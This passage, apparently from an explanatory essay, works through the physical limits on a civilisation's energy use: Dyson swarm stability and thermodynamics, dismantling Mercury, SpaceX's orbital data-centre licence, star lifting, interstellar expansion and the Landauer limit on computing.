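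Waste heat therefore limits a civilisation that stays on its planet and wants to keep it habitable. Few ways of living on Earth avoid this limit, since efficient machines help only if total energy use stops rising. Waste heat does not limit energy use in space, where people can add radiating surface as they need it. To reach the Dyson limit, a civilisation would have to raise its power use to more than ten billion times the level that would make Earth unlivable, and almost all of that growth would have to happen away from Earth.

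## Could a civilisation capture and use all of a star's output?

No law of physics prevents a civilisation from catching nearly all of its star's light. A swarm of separate collectors could do this for as long as something kept steering them, but a solid shell could not. The civilisation could turn at most about 93 percent of the light's energy into useful work. It is much less certain that anyone could build such a swarm, because estimates of quick construction assume factories that copy themselves.

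### Solid shells

The compressive stress in a shell that does not rotate is GMρ/(2r). At Earth's distance from the Sun, a steel shell would have to withstand 3.5 × 10^12 pascals, well over a thousand times what strong steel can take. Graphene, a form of carbon and one of the strongest materials known, is much less dense, but a graphene shell would still have to withstand 10^12 pascals. That is about eight times what graphene can take when pulled, and sheets buckle under compression at far lower stresses.

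A shell farther from the star is under less stress. A steel shell could support its own weight at about 1,700 times Earth's distance from the Sun, but a shell there only one millimetre thick would have more than three times the Sun's mass.

A uniform shell would also drift, because the star's gravity exerts no net force on it. McInnes (2025), cited in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026), found that in a system with two large bodies, a rigid shell can stay in place if it encloses the smaller one. This does not help with a shell around the Sun, which is by far the largest body in the solar system.

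### Swarms that need steering

Collectors on independent orbits avoid both problems but can collide. The plane of every orbit passes through the star's centre, so two circular orbits of the same size and different tilts always cross at two points. A swarm that covers the star in every direction needs orbits at every tilt. Builders could avoid crossings by giving each ring of collectors a slightly different radius, as long as the rings stayed in their orbits.

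Lacki (2026), in *Dust to Dust*, summarises work from 2025 on what happens when nobody maintains a swarm. If the orbits are random, the typical time before another collector hits a given one is roughly

t = (t_orb / F) × (d / r)

where t_orb is the time one orbit takes, F is the total area of the collectors divided by the area of the sphere they lie on, d is the thickness of the swarm and r its radius. For a swarm that covers the whole star, F is about 1. Dyson's layer, a million kilometres thick at twice Earth's distance, has an orbital period of 2.8 years and a d/r of 1/300, so each collector would last about three and a half days. If the swarm were as thick as its own radius, each would last about three years.

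The real destruction would go faster, because the collectors would collide at close to their orbital speed and each collision would produce many fragments, any of which could shatter another collector. Further collisions would grind the debris down to pieces about a micron across, small enough for starlight to blow them out of the system.

Orderly orbits would not prevent collisions permanently. Lacki considered collectors in concentric belts, each with only a small range of tilts. Collectors in the same belt would approach each other more slowly, but they would also be packed into less space, and the two effects cancel. A planet like Jupiter would stretch some tilted orbits at Earth's distance into long ellipses and back over about 150,000 years, and the collectors' own heat radiation would push them off course. Even a swarm that blocked only a little of a Sun-like star's light would last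 just about a million years.

A civilisation living on a swarm's power would presumably maintain it. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, conclude that any Dyson sphere must be a swarm with continuous collision avoidance and debris control. They think small collectors could steer without fuel, using the pressure of light on their panels and of the heat leaving their radiators. The swarm would still depend on this steering for as long as it existed. If control failed for a few years, the civilisation could lose most of its energy supply once the orbits began to cross.

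### Collectors that float on light

Collectors need not orbit at all if they are light enough. Light pushes on whatever it hits, and both this push and gravity weaken with the square of the distance from the star. A mirror light enough for the two to balance will therefore hover at any distance. The mass per square metre at which this happens is

σ* = L / (2πGMc)

where L is the star's luminosity, M its mass and c the speed of light. For the Sun it is 1.5 grams per square metre, about a fiftieth of the weight of office paper. A swarm of hovering mirrors goes by the name of a Dyson bubble.

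Such a mirror would drift after a small nudge, because nothing would pull it back. Close to the star, where the star no longer looks like a point, the balance is unstable and the mirror would fall in or fly away. McInnes found that a dense cloud of mirrors can be stable, because the inner mirrors shade the outer ones. If a mirror moves outwards, more of the cloud lies between it and the star, so the light pushes it less and gravity pulls it back. If it moves inwards, the light gets stronger and pushes it out. The mirrors further out have to be lighter for this to work.

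The calculation covers small disturbances of ideal mirrors that keep facing the star, and McInnes notes that light scattering inside the cloud could destabilise it. A single huge mirror floating above a star is unstable if its mass is spread evenly, but it can be stable if most of the mass lies in a ring around its edge and it floats at a height of at least 0.71 times the ring's radius.

A mirror that reflects all the light collects no energy. A collector that absorbs the light gets only half as much push from it as a mirror does, so sunlight can hold the collector up against the Sun's gravity only if its mass is at most 0.77 grams per square metre, including its electronics and the machinery that uses the power. At that density, enough collectors to cover the whole sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun would have a mass of 2.2 × 10^20 kg, about 0.3 percent of the Moon's. The supply of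 material would then hardly be a limit, but no one has made a working solar collector anywhere near that light.

### How much of the light can do work

Entropy limits how much of a star's output can be turned into work. It is a measure of disorder that no process can reduce overall, and all heat carries some. Sunlight carries little because it comes from a surface at 5,772 K. Each joule brings at least 4/(3 × 5,772), or 0.00023, joules per kelvin of entropy. A collector in steady operation must radiate that entropy away, and at a temperature of T kelvin, each joule per kelvin of entropy carries away T joules of heat. At 300 K, the collector loses at least 300 × 0.00023, or 0.069, joules of each joule of sunlight, which leaves at most 93 percent to do work.

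The full formula, known as the Landsberg limit after the physicist Peter Landsberg, is

η = 1 − (4/3)(T/Ts) + (1/3)(T/Ts)^4

where Ts is the temperature of the star's surface. The last term is negligible at 300 K.

Colder radiators waste less energy, but the area they need grows as 1/T^4, where T is their temperature. The work that a civilisation does with the energy also ends up as heat, except for energy that leaves as radio beams or the motion of spacecraft. The radiators must therefore get rid of the whole 3.8 × 10^26 W, not just the 7 percent lost in conversion. The table assumes a complete sphere that radiates from its outer surface.

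| Temperature of waste heat | Radius, as a multiple of Earth's distance | Most that can do work | Area, compared with 300 K | Work per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 | 77% | 1/123 | 43,600 W |
| 600 K | 0.43 | 86% | 1/16 | 6,330 W |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 93% | 1 | 427 W |
| 150 K | 6.9 | 97% | 16 | 28 W |
| 100 K | 15 | 98% | 81 | 5.5 W |

Cooling the sphere from 300 K to 150 K gains less than four percentage points of efficiency and takes sixteen times the area.

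Real solar cells fall well short of the 93 percent limit. Even an ideal stack of infinitely many kinds of cell, each tuned to its own colour, converts at most 69 percent of ordinary unfocused sunlight. Panels that are 25 percent efficient would generate 9.5 × 10^25 W of electricity from the Sun's whole output. Electricity use growing by one percent a year would reach that level 131 years before it reached the 93 percent limit. If energy use is measured as primary energy, efficiency makes no difference, because a civilisation that caught all the light would be at the Dyson limit however much of it the panels wasted.

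### The best use of limited material

Judging by the last column of the table, a civilisation with enough material for only a limited area of collectors would get far more work from each square metre by putting them close to the star. In theory, the work per square metre keeps rising until the sphere reaches about 0.69 times the temperature of the star's surface, or about 4,000 K for the Sun. Hardly any material stays solid at that temperature, so the collectors' melting point would limit how close they could be.

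In a 2023 paper on the thermodynamics of Dyson spheres, Jason Wright found that a small, hot sphere is generally the best use of mass. He also found little or no advantage in nested spheres, in which each layer runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. A single layer can already come close to the thermodynamic limit, so an outer layer adds little except mass.

The same holds for computing. Halving the temperature halves the minimum energy each operation needs, but it cuts the power each square metre can radiate by a factor of sixteen, so each square metre can do only an eighth as much computing. Curtis and colleagues think Dyson spheres would likely be between about 100 K and an upper limit somewhere from 1,000 to 3,000 K, though they mention that some researchers have argued for much colder ones.

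Hot swarms would be harder to maintain. At 0.43 times Earth's distance, an orbit takes about 100 days, so if control were lost, collisions would begin about eight times sooner than at 1.7 times Earth's distance. Lacki expects abandoned swarms to last longest far from their stars. Wright's optimum therefore suits a civilisation that has little material but is confident it can maintain the swarm.

### Effects on Earth and on the Sun

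A complete swarm would make Earth uninhabitable unless its builders controlled where the waste heat went. A swarm at twice Earth's distance from the Sun would let sunlight reach the planet, but its infrared glow would fall on Earth from every direction, adding 340 W/m² to the 238 W/m² Earth now absorbs. In the simple energy balance used for waste heat on the ground, the average temperature would rise from 15 °C to about 86 °C, and the oceans would start to evaporate.

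Putting the swarm inside Earth's orbit does not avoid this. At Mercury's distance, the swarm would be at about 630 K and would radiate all the Sun's power as infrared. A gap that always let sunlight through to Earth would take up less than one percent of the sphere, but Earth would receive its normal sunlight plus equal power in infrared, and would absorb the same total of 578 W/m². Without the gap, Earth would absorb about 340 W/m² and be in the dark.

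Builders who wanted to keep Earth as it is would have to stop at a few percent of the Sun's output or aim the heat away from the planet. In 2025 the solar cell researcher Ian Marius Peters calculated that a partial photovoltaic Dyson sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could generate about four percent of the Sun's output while warming Earth by less than 3 K. The simple balance gives a similar result. Collectors at that distance, radiating equally from both faces, could catch about seven percent of the light before they warmed Earth by 3 K, and they would convert only part of it. At one percent growth a year, energy use would pass four percent of the Sun's output about 320 years before the Dyson limit. Mullan and Haqq-Misra's suggestion of building a swarm and leaving the Earth alone would therefore fail long before the swarm was complete.

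A swarm could also affect the star, because any light it sends back warms the star's surface. For a black sphere at temperature T around a star with surface temperature Ts, the returned share is (T/Ts)^4. Around the Sun, that is 7 millionths at 300 K but 7 percent at 3,000 K, and badly aimed mirrors could return much more. Macy Huston and Wright modelled such stars in 2022 and found the strongest effects in small stars whose gas churns all the way through. These stars swell and cool, and their fusion slows. In stars like the Sun, the changes mostly stay near the surface. The effect would matter only for very hot or very reflective swarms, and it would reduce the power they could collect.

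### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, is the best-known argument that a Dyson swarm could be built. They wanted to know whether a civilisation could gather enough energy to send probes to other galaxies. Their plan uses Mercury, which is close to the Sun, is rich in iron and has no atmosphere. Machines would mine the planet, launch the material and turn it into thin collectors, which would power more mining.

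They made these assumptions:

- The collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power.
- A tenth of that power goes into launching material. The rest goes into mining and processing, or is lost.
- It takes five years to turn material into working collectors in the right orbits.
- Half of Mercury's mass is suitable for collectors.

Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would come to 3.9 kg per square metre, the same as a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. Launching a kilogram from Mercury's surface takes 9 million joules.

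Suppose the machines start with one square kilometre of collectors. Sunlight there is about 9,000 W/m², so the collectors supply 3 GW, of which 0.3 GW is used to lift 33 kg of material per second. Over five years this adds up to 5.3 million tonnes, half of which is enough for about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. The table repeats this calculation, assuming that each five-year batch starts work all at once.

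| Year | Collecting area (km²) | Power supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 GW |
| 5 | 670 | 2 TW |
| 10 | 450,000 | 1.4 × 10^15 W |
| 15 | 3 × 10^8 | 9 × 10^17 W |
| 20 | 2 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^20 W |
| 25 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^23 W |

By year 25 the collectors cover 0.3 percent of the sphere, but they supply enough power to launch all of Mercury in a little over two years. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that dismantling the planet would take 31 years in total, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

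The result is not very sensitive to the efficiency of the collectors and launchers. If together they were a hundred times less efficient, the job would take about a century. This is because a collector recovers the energy it required in under three days, so the five years of building time limit how fast the work can go.

The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on factories that can copy themselves from raw rock, which nobody has built. The calculation includes the material and energy needed for the collectors but not for the mines, launchers and workshops, which would have to multiply just as fast. In the calculation, the collecting area doubles about every six and a half months. Binder estimated that an economy in which robots build more robots would double in about a year, but that was on Earth, starting with existing industries. At one doubling a year, going from one square kilometre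 to the full sphere would take 55 years.

Waste heat is a more basic difficulty. In year 25 the launchers alone would use 4 × 10^22 W. If one percent of that became heat on the ground, Mercury's surface would have to be at about 3,100 K to radiate it away, and the mines would melt. A surface kept at 700 K, about as hot as Mercury's day side is now, would radiate 10^18 W. Taking the planet apart needs at least 1.8 × 10^30 J, so if the launchers wasted an additional 10 percent of that as heat, radiating that heat at 700 K would take about 5,600 years.

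There are ways around this. Rock that leaves hot takes some of the heat with it, and the builders could do nearly all the processing in space. With much thinner collectors, at 0.1 kg per square metre, they would need to dig up less than three percent of Mercury, which would cut the 5,600 years to about 240. Asteroids would be easier still to mine because their gravity is weak.

If energy use grows by one percent a year, it will not reach the Dyson limit for about 3,060 years, and a civilisation could spend most of that time building the collectors. Construction speed would limit energy use only if growth were much faster.

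### A million satellites

In January 2026 the rocket company SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites into Earth orbit. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company called the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization".

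The FCC granted SpaceX's application on 25 November 2026. In the order, quoted by David (2026) in *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation*, the agency wrote that the grant will let SpaceX "pioneer emergent technology". According to Imperatrice (2026) in *« Civilisation de Kardachev de type II »*, the agency also adopted the company's language, saying that the project would bring humanity closer to Type II.

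The FCC's notice of the application gives no figure for power, but SpaceX's filing for its public share offering sets a goal of adding 100 GW of computing capacity in orbit each year (cited in Canales, 2026, *Starmind*). Each year's addition would be 2.6 × 10^-16 of the Sun's output. At a steady 100 GW a year, SpaceX would need 3.8 × 10^15 years to reach the Dyson limit. Growing from 100 GW to the limit would take 52 doublings.

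The size of the satellites sets an upper limit on the power the constellation could collect. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives their size as 70 to 75 metres. If each were a solid disc 75 metres across that always faced the Sun, it would catch 6 MW of sunlight. A million of them would catch 6 TW, which is less than a third of what humanity uses now and about one part in 60 trillion of the Sun's output. The power actually collected must be lower, since the satellites are unlikely to be discs and their panels will convert only part of the light.

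SpaceX may never launch close to a million satellites. The licence requires the first by November 2033 and, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026), all of them by 2040. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX says its 100 GW goal would take thousands of launches a year, but the authorities have so far approved or cleared about 145 a year for Starship, its largest rocket. Four independent cost models estimate that computing in orbit costs roughly one and a half to more than three times as much as on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the application, but the launch figures do not depend on Canales's forecast.

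The satellites would face Lacki's collision problem on a small scale. SpaceX plans to put them between 500 and 1,002 km up. If a million satellites, each with a cross-section of 1,000 square metres, moved there on random orbits without steering, each would collide with another about every 16 months. Working satellites steer and keep to planned orbits, but dead ones do not. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for orbits below 600 km, according to Canales, and the company's layout puts nearly all the satellites higher than that.

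Satellites in these orbits could not collect enough power for a Type II civilisation, however many there were. A disc that reached 1,002 km above the Earth's surface on all sides would catch 2.3 × 10^17 W of sunlight, only a third more than the Earth does and less than a billionth of the Sun's output. A Type II swarm would have to orbit the Sun, and nearly all of its material would have to come from somewhere other than Earth.

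## Could a civilisation use more power than its star gives off?

A civilisation could exceed the Dyson limit by using its star's matter as fuel or by collecting the light of other stars. The limit depends on how fast a star burns, and a star contains far more energy than it will ever give off as light. But neither method would support exponential growth for long. If a civilisation ran on starlight and its energy use grew by one percent a year, growth would have to slow within about 2,000 years of reaching the Dyson limit, because the civilisation couldn't reach new stars faster than light.

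### How much energy the Sun contains

Einstein's formula E = Mc² gives the total energy equivalent of a mass M, where c is the speed of light. For the Sun, with a mass of 2 × 10^30 kg, it is 1.8 × 10^47 J. The Sun radiates 1.2 × 10^34 J a year, so over a life of ten billion years it gives off about 0.07 percent of that energy. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) puts the share for stars in general at less than 0.1 percent.

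Fusing hydrogen into helium releases 0.7 percent of the hydrogen's mass as energy. About 70 percent of the Sun is hydrogen, so fusing all of it would release 0.5 percent of the Sun's mass as energy, equal to 73 billion years of sunlight at the present rate. Most of the Sun's hydrogen will never fuse because only the core is hot and dense enough.

Matter falling towards a black hole can release much more energy. It spirals inwards in a disc, where friction heats it until it glows, and this light escapes before the matter falls in. Ord gives the yield as 5.7 percent of the mass, which is for a black hole that does not spin. In theory, the yield can reach 42 percent for one that spins as fast as possible. The Sun is too light to become a black hole, so a civilisation would have to make one or travel to one.

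The last column of the table shows how long each supply would last if energy use kept growing by one percent a year after reaching the Dyson limit. It uses the formula for a finite stock, t = ln(1 + rT)/r, where r is the growth rate and T is the number of years the supply would last if used at a constant rate equal to the Sun's present output.

| Supply | Share of the Sun's mass released | Years of sunlight at the present rate | Years it lasts at 1% growth |
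|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun's natural output over its life | 0.07% | 10 billion | 1,840 |
| Fusion of all its hydrogen | 0.5% | 73 billion | 2,040 |
| Black hole that does not spin | 5.7% | 840 billion | 2,290 |
| Black hole with the fastest possible spin | 42% | 6.2 trillion | 2,490 |
| All of its mass | 100% | 15 trillion | 2,570 |

The last supply is about 1,500 times larger than the first, but it lasts only 730 years longer.

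### Burning the Sun's matter faster

To use the hydrogen that the Sun will not burn, a civilisation would first have to get it out. The physicist David Criswell popularised this idea under the name star lifting. In one version, machines would give energy to the gas at the Sun's surface until it moved fast enough to escape. Lifting one kilogram out of the Sun's gravity takes at least 1.9 × 10^11 J. Fusing the hydrogen in that kilogram would release 4.4 × 10^14 J, about 2,300 times as much.

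Most research on star lifting aims to make a star burn more slowly, since removing mass lowers the pressure in the core and slows fusion. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) describes a simulation in which a civilisation removes 5 × 10^19 kg a year for 5.1 billion years, a total of 13 percent of the Sun's mass. Removing it would take about one percent of the Sun's output, and the collectors would need 0.7 percent of Mercury's mass. If the civilisation also fused the hydrogen it removed, it would get 1.8 times the Sun's output in addition to the sunlight.

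*Lazarus Stars* (Scoggins and Kipping, 2022) considers cutting a star like the Sun down to a red dwarf with a tenth of its mass and later feeding the removed material back in. The paper estimates that this could keep the star shining for about 50 trillion years. The energy from all the Sun's hydrogen, spread over that time, averages about 1/700 of the Sun's present output. A civilisation with this much control over its star could choose whether to make it bright or long-lived.

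Burning hydrogen faster than the Sun does is harder than burning it more slowly. Ordinary hydrogen fuses so slowly that a cubic metre of the Sun's core produces less than 300 watts, about as much as three resting people. Engineers are developing fusion reactors, but these use much rarer forms of hydrogen. Only heavier stars are known to burn ordinary hydrogen quickly on a large scale. A star ten times as massive as the Sun shines several thousand times as brightly and burns out in roughly 20 million years. If a civilisation could merge ten Suns into one, it would get several hundred times as much power as from the ten separately.

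The astronomer Martin Beech has examined other ways of changing a star, such as mixing fresh hydrogen into its core or altering how fast it spins. According to *Starry Messages* (2010), many, and probably most, astronomers think that engineering a star is impossible. The energy budget does not rule it out, but nobody has a design for the machinery.

### Luminosity and mass as separate limits

In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024) propose treating the Kardashev scale as a "luminosity limit", the most energy a civilisation can get from starlight within a given region. They set a higher limit, based on mass, at c² times the total mass in the region.

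Unlike the luminosity limit, which is a rate, the mass limit is a fixed stock, so the power it allows depends on how long the civilisation wants the stock to last. If X is annual energy use, t the number of years and E the energy equivalent of the mass, then X × t must be less than E. A civilisation living on the Sun's matter for ten billion years could use at most about 1,500 times the Sun's present output, even if it turned all the mass into energy. Extracting the energy with a non-spinning black hole would allow 84 times the Sun's output, and hydrogen fusion only about seven times.

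Haqq-Misra and his colleagues also argue that no civilisation living on starlight can quite reach the luminosity limit, because some of the energy is always lost before it does useful work. The Dyson limit includes all the energy collected, so this loss does not affect it.

They then claim that star lifting takes more energy than the luminosity limit allows. This claim depends on a curve they fitted between the planetary and universal levels of the Kardashev scale, E = R^1.5 × 10^13.4, where E is in joules a year and R is the region's radius in metres. At about Earth's distance from the Sun, the curve gives a limit of only 8 × 10^29 J a year, but the Sun sends 1.2 × 10^34 J a year through a sphere of any radius around it. Their estimates for star lifting, 2.4 × 10^31 to 2.4 × 10^33 J a year, are 0.2 to 20 percent of the Sun's output. Lifting the matter therefore stays under the Dyson limit,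 and only burning it could exceed the limit.

Their most extreme case is the "stellivore", a hypothetical civilisation or organism that feeds on a star. Vidal has suggested that some known pairs of stars, in which a small dense star pulls gas from its companion, could be examples. Energy use is about 20,000 times the Sun's output in the mildest case they list, which involves a white dwarf (the dense remnant of a star like the Sun). At that rate, the Sun's whole mass would last at most 750 million years. Astronomers can explain such pairs without any civilisation, and the three researchers offer the idea as a hypothesis to test.

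### Radiators and fuel

The civilisation would have to radiate away all the extra power as heat. A sphere radiating 1,000 times the Sun's output at 300 K would need a radius of 54 times Earth's distance from the Sun, well beyond Neptune's orbit.

The radiators would also need material. At one kilogram per square metre, the planets together could supply enough to radiate 3,200 times the Sun's output. Energy use growing by one percent a year would reach that level about 800 years after the Dyson limit. The Sun contains roughly ten times the planets' total mass in elements heavier than helium, and using that material would add 230 years. Running the radiators at 1,000 K would cut the area needed by a factor of 123 and add another 480 years.

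If a civilisation made its radiators from the planets and ran them at 300 K, its energy use would stop growing long before its fuel ran out. By the time its energy use reached 3,200 times the Sun's output, it would have used only 320,000 years' worth of sunlight out of the 73 billion years' worth that its hydrogen could supply. If it then held its energy use steady, the hydrogen would last about 23 million years, whereas the Sun left alone would shine for about another five billion years.

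### Expanding to other stars

A civilisation that needed more power could also collect light from other stars. Nachtrieb and Smith worked out when it would have to expand at the speed of light to keep growing. Suppose it has settled every star within a radius X, and the stars give off an average power ρ per unit of volume. Its total power is

P = (4/3)π × X³ × ρ

Power grows with the cube of the radius, so a radius that grows by one percent adds three percent to the power. For power to grow at a rate r, the radius must therefore grow at r/3, and the edge of the settled region must move at a speed of

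dX/dt = r × X / 3

The required speed rises with the radius. It reaches the speed of light when

X = 3c/r

Light travels one light year a year, so at one percent growth (r = 0.01) this radius is 300 light years.

The table gives the radius for several growth rates. The last two columns use the brightness that Nachtrieb and Smith assumed for the nearby Galaxy.

| Growth rate | Radius at which expansion must reach light speed | Power within it, compared with the Sun's | Years after the Dyson limit |
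|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 light years | 440,000 times | 1,300 |
| 2% | 150 light years | 55,000 times | 550 |
| 3% | 100 light years | 16,000 times | 320 |
| 15% | 20 light years | 130 times | 32 |

From then on, the radius can grow by only one light year a year, so power grows at most with the cube of time. The maximum annual growth rate is 3c/X, where X is the radius, so it falls as the region expands. At a radius of 3,000 light years, it is 0.1 percent. The actual rate would be lower because the Galaxy is a thin disc. Once the region is wider than the disc is thick, it gains new stars only around its rim, and power grows with the square of time.

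Real ships would be slower than light. If they travelled at a tenth of light speed, a civilisation growing by one percent a year would reach its maximum expansion speed at a radius of 30 light years, with a thousandth of the power in the table. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) mention that civilisations that grow aggressively might collapse because growth outpaces migration.

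Growth could last longer than Nachtrieb and Smith's limit allows. Their civilisation settles stars only when it needs the power, so its edge is still only 300 light years away after 4,360 years. Settlers could leave much earlier and build collectors before the power was needed. If they left today at the speed of light, the settled region's radius in light years would always equal the number of years that had passed. I estimate from the distribution of the Galaxy's light that energy use growing by one percent a year would then overtake the supply after about 5,000 years, and at two percent after about 2,400. Growth on starlight could not last longer at those rates, because settlers cannot travel faster than light.

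### Why Type III would take much longer than 5,800 years

A civilisation that lives on starlight could not reach Type III in the 5,800 years Kardashev projected. Light takes about 77,000 years to get from the Sun to the far edge of the Galaxy, and settlers who left today at light speed would reach only about one percent of the Galaxy's starlight in 5,800 years.

Osmanov (2025), in *Megastructures of type-III civilizations orbiting galaxies*, similarly estimates that a civilisation whose energy use grew by one percent a year would become Type III in about 6,000 years. Because travelling to a structure outside the Galaxy would take about 100,000 years even at light speed, he concludes that a civilisation attempting it would most likely already be Type III. But a civilisation powered by the Galaxy's stars would also need tens of thousands of years to reach them.

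Going from the Sun's output to the whole Galaxy's in 77,000 years would require average growth of about 0.03 percent a year. Dutil and Dumas calculated that a civilisation growing at two percent a year would reach Type III in 2,729 years, but added that energy considerations allow only a few parts per million a year over a million years. By my arithmetic, growing from the Dyson limit to the Galaxy's full output over a million years would take about 24 parts per million a year. That is higher than their figure but still hundreds of times lower than one percent.

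Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away and perhaps twice as bright as ours. Adding it would roughly triple a Type III civilisation's power, but the journey would take at least 2.5 million years, so growth would average less than one part in two million a year.

### Black holes as power stations

A large black hole can outshine all the stars in its galaxy, so a galaxy's starlight is not a firm limit either. Curtis and colleagues give outputs of 10^37 to 10^40 W for actively feeding black holes with a million to a billion times the Sun's mass, compared with 0.9 to 2.6 × 10^37 W for all the Milky Way's stars.

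The brightness of a feeding black hole has a rough upper limit, called the Eddington limit. Light from the disc pushes incoming gas outwards, and above a certain brightness this push is stronger than gravity. Some black holes seem to exceed the limit. For the black hole at the centre of our Galaxy, which has about four million times the Sun's mass, the limit is about 5 × 10^37 W, or two to six times the light of all the Galaxy's stars. It now gives off less than a millionth of that because little matter is falling in. Curtis and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants discussed steering stars into such a black hole to feed it. Running ours at the limit would take about one star like the Sun every six years.

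Feeding stars to a galaxy's central black hole would raise the maximum power available from the galaxy several times over and make the fuel last longer, since a star dropped into a black hole can yield more than 50 times the energy it would have given off as light. It would not restore exponential growth at anything like one percent a year, because the Eddington limit rises in proportion to the black hole's mass, and a black hole feeding at the limit takes about 19 million years to double its mass. The Milky Way's central black hole is also 27,000 light years away.

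### The reachable universe

The expansion of space sets the outermost limit on how far a civilisation could spread beyond the Galaxy. Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and the expansion is speeding up, so light that leaves Earth now will never reach the furthest of them. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the region we can still affect the "affectable universe". It extends to galaxies that are now 16.5 billion light years away and contains about 20 billion galaxies. The observable universe extends 46.4 billion light years, so more than 95 percent of the galaxies in it are already out of reach.

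Ord puts the power of all the starlight in this region at 4 × 10^46 W, about 10^20 times the Sun's output (K = 4.06). The table compares how soon energy use would grow to need each supply with how soon anyone could reach it.

| Supply | Power | Years at 1% growth, ignoring distance | Least travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 W | 3,060 | minutes |
| Stars within 300 light years | 1.7 × 10^32 W | 4,360 | 300 years |
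| The Milky Way | about 1.4 × 10^37 W | 5,490 | 77,000 years |
| The reachable universe | 4 × 10^46 W | 7,670 | 30 billion years for half the galaxies |

The final figure is an upper bound. Ord expects many of today's stars to have burned out before settlers arrive, though others will have formed. Slower ships would also reach far fewer galaxies. At a constant tenth of light speed, they could travel only a tenth as far and reach a thousandth as many galaxies.

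Armstrong and Sandberg, who would use their Mercury swarm to launch probes, calculated that the probes could reach 4.1 billion galaxies at 99 percent of light speed, 762 million at 80 percent and 116 million at 50 percent. These numbers fall faster than Ord's rule predicts because the probes coast, losing speed relative to the galaxies around them as space expands, while Ord's ships accelerate repeatedly to hold their speed. The two papers also use different estimates of how many galaxies there are.

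A star gives off more than enough energy for a civilisation to spread beyond it. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that about six hours of the Sun's output, collected at one-third efficiency, would launch two 15-tonne fusion probes towards every galaxy reachable at 80 percent of light speed. There is also little hurry, because the number of reachable galaxies falls by about three a year, according to Ord, and a delay of 100 million years would lose two percent of them. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 or so galaxies of our own group would still be reachable.

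The whole region probably could not belong to one civilisation in any useful sense. Ord calculates that a ship could travel at most 8.2 billion light years and still return, a distance that takes in about 2 billion galaxies. In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2022) found that if a civilisation expands faster than about 26 percent of light speed, signals from most of the volume it finally occupies can never reach home. Its parts could each use the energy around them but could not pool it.

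The physicist Dan Hooper has proposed bringing the stars together instead, pushed by their own light. According to Centauri Dreams' *A Look at Dark Energy & Long-Term Survival*, a civilisation that started now and travelled at up to a tenth of light speed could gather suitable stars from about 160 million light years around. The stars would give it a larger shared store of fuel, but only after more than a billion years of travel.

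All these distances assume that the expansion of space keeps accelerating. The boundary exists only in that case (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025). Ord writes that if the acceleration stopped for good, a civilisation could in principle reach any number of galaxies, although most of their matter might have decayed by the time it arrived, or other civilisations might have got there first.

The expansion of the universe would make little difference to when exponential growth ends, because growth would fail while the settlers were still inside our own Galaxy. Suppose they left today at the speed of light and could turn all the ordinary matter they reached into energy, with no waste and no trouble getting rid of heat. After 7,700 years they would have reached stars and gas with roughly a billion times the Sun's mass. If their energy use grew by one percent a year from today's 20 TW, they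 would have used up all that matter by then, about 4,600 years after passing the Dyson limit.

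## How much can be done with a fixed supply of energy?

A civilisation whose energy use has stopped growing can still do more each year if it uses less energy for each task. Physicists can calculate the limits of this best for computing. At 300 K, the Sun's output is enough to erase about 10^47 bits a second, and computers that erase fewer bits per calculation could do more with the same energy. If the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, a finite store of energy almost certainly could not support unlimited thought.

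### The least energy needed to erase a bit

A random bit can be in either of two states, 0 or 1, which gives it an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, which leaves one possible state and no entropy. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. As Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) show in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes heat of T × k ln 2. Erasing a bit therefore costs at least

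E = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit of information at 300 K takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 J, a minimum known as the Landauer limit. Dividing the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 W by this gives 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second, or 1.2 × 10^47 after allowing for the 7 percent of sunlight's energy that cannot do work.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit depends on the temperature at which the heat is finally radiated into space. Cooling the chips below that temperature does not reduce the total, because even an ideal refrigerator would use all the energy saved. A swarm that radiated its heat at 3 K, just above the 2.7 K of the cosmic background radiation, could erase a hundred times as many bits as one radiating at 300 K with the same power. Its radiators would have to form a sphere about half a light year in radius.

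A swarm performing 10^47 erasures a second might not work as one computer. Curtis and colleagues estimate that a signal would take about ten minutes to cross a swarm around a Sun-like star, and suggest that such delays may matter more than power in determining whether a swarm can work as a single mind.

### How far today's computers are from the limit

In *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, Gurses (2026) compiled the energy used by hundreds of machines and organisms. The paper's table includes El Capitan, which led the list of the world's fastest supercomputers through 2025.

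| Operation | Energy (J) | Multiple of the Landauer limit at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, per bit of its results | 2.6 × 10^-13 | 90 million |
| Switching one modern logic gate | 6.5 × 10^-16 | 230,000 |
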